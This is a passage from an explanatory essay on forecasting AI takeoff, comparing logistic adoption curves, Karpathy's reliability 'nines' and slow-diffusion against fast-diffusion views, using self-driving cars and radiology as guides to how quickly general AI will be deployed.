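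The delay can enter a model as a curve. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, multiplies the share of tasks that AI can do by the share of those tasks that firms have actually automated, which follows

*d*(*t*) = *d̄* / (1 + e^(−*κ*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *d̄* is the ceiling on adoption, *t*₀ is the year adoption reaches half the ceiling, and *κ* is the speed of adoption. Going from 20 to 95 percent of the ceiling takes 4.3/*κ* years. Davidson's guess of about ten years from 20 percent to more than 95 percent of tasks corresponds to a *κ* of about 0.43, if the ceiling is 100 percent and AI can already do the tasks. Chen's central long-run values are 0.60 for the share of tasks AI can do and 0.80 for the ceiling, so firms would automate at most 48 percent of tasks. A forecaster could use the diagnosis to replace a single curve for the whole economy with separate curves,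 giving AI research a high *κ* and hospitals a low one.

The forecast should weight separate runs of the model by the probability of each explanation. For example, a forecaster who thinks there is a 14 percent chance that deployment is what keeps AI from reading all of a hospital's scans can run the model once with the ability already present and once without it, then weight the two results 14 to 86. Averaging the dates before running the model would describe a world that neither explanation predicts.

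Forecasters also need to estimate how far apart in time different fields cross. Takeoff in Davidson's sense can be slow even if every field crosses quickly, because the fields may cross in different decades. Programs beat the world chess champion in 1997 and a leading Go player in 2016, and software still can't read all of a hospital's scans alone.

Expert surveys also imply a delay between capability and deployment. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. That 69-year gap is far longer than any delay measured in driving or radiology. It may reflect the wording of the questions more than the researchers' considered views, since different framings in the same survey could move an estimate by 10 to 15 years.

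### Forecasters who expect slow spread

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread only as fast as organisations and institutions can adapt, and safety concerns to slow it most where mistakes are dangerous. Sarma and colleagues group them with economic sceptics, who may accept that very capable AI will arrive soon but still expect it to take decades to transform the economy. The reasons include shortages of factories and robots, the cost of reorganising firms, and opposition from workers and the public. In the diagnoses above, empty robotaxis and national screening guidelines are obstacles of this kind.

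Waymo's tenfold growth in under two years is a point against them, since it suggests that use can rise quickly once a system is good enough. They could reply that its rides are still a tiny share of American travel, and that the growth came only after more than 15 years of work.

Karpathy also expects slow progress, but for a different reason. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described a "march of nines". The first nine is a system that works 90 percent of the time, the second is one that works 99 percent of the time, and each further nine takes about as much work as the one before. By his estimate, Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there, or one every 1.7 to 2.5 years. At that pace, five more would take 8 to 12 years.

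METR's measurement of Tesla's software suggests even slower progress. If the length of drive the software can complete is inversely proportional to its failure rate, each added nine of reliability makes that drive ten times longer. That takes 3.3 doublings, or about five and a half years at 20 months each. The comparison is loose, because METR covered a different period and the meaning of a nine depends on whether failures are counted per trip or per mile.

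Karpathy attributes the lag to limited capability, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor mostly attribute it to slow deployment, which they also blame for slow learning. Karpathy said in the same interview that self-driving was nowhere near done, that services such as Waymo's were uneconomical, and that they still relied on people, who now worked remotely and out of sight. Waymo's staffing figures have since weakened his point about remote staff, but its empty miles leave open whether the service is economical. His test for success was also stricter than the one used above, because it required self-driving at a scale where people no longer need a driving licence.

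The two theories predict different things about AI laboratories. If organisations cause the delay, a laboratory that reorganises around its own agents could move quickly. If insufficient reliability causes it, the laboratory still has to work through the same successive nines of reliability (99%, 99.9% and so on), at least for work in which mistakes are serious. Karpathy expects this to be true of production software, as it is of driving, but not of quick prototypes.

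### Forecasters who expect barriers to give way

Davidson thinks very capable AI might shorten the usual delay, partly by persuading regulators. He also expects a feedback loop in which even partly automating AI research speeds up the development of better AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that firms have to rebuild their processes around today's chatbots, but could bring in a system that works like a remote employee almost as easily as a new colleague. The economic effect of such a system could therefore arrive suddenly. Sarma and colleagues cite him among those who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at human level, as early as the late 2020s.

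How far this holds depends on the barrier. A more capable system could plausibly remove most integration problems, since it could use a hospital's existing software the way a person does, and it could also lower costs. Proof is harder to speed up, because a screening trial has to wait for interval cancers to appear no matter how capable the software is. Officials who oppose robotaxis because drivers will lose their jobs would probably oppose better robotaxis more strongly.

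Waymo's crash record has not persuaded reluctant officials in some of the largest American cities, which counts somewhat against Davidson's argument. This evidence is weak, because Davidson has in mind a general AI system that can persuade people, and Waymo's system only drives. It would be better to observe AI agents handling the paperwork for regulatory approval. Davidson's argument would be much stronger if companies that used these agents got products through the same regulator much faster than other companies, with no more failures afterwards.

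The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because someone can expect hospitals to take decades to deploy AI and AI laboratories to take a few years. Knowing whether capability or deployment is holding AI back in medicine and transport gives little guidance about the laboratories.

### Whether narrow systems are good guides to general ones

General models have passed expert baselines much faster than self-driving cars did. Margondai and colleagues find that when models do pass experts, they have repeatedly taken one to two years to do so. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best model scored 39 percent in late 2023, while specialists scored 65. Models passed the specialists within roughly a year. General models also learn from data outside the field being tested and need no fleet of vehicles, so a forecaster has good reason to expect them to pass experts faster than self-driving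 cars did.

But the one to two years cover progress on bounded tests, while the 17 years cover progress to dependable work on real streets. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis of METR's data in which the tasks a model completes 80 percent of the time are about a quarter as long as those it completes half the time, and tasks it completes with near-perfect reliability are far shorter still. General models therefore also face Karpathy's nines of reliability. Margondai and colleagues also report that robots succeed at only 12 percent of real household tasks, so driving may remain a reasonable guide for physical work.

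Older systems are most useful when the new case shares the features that caused their lag. Driving is therefore a better guide to AI that controls a power station than to AI that writes code in a test environment. In radiology, CheXNet beat a panel of radiologists on one disease in 2017. A forecaster who used that result to date the crossing for reading whole scans would have been at least nine years too early.
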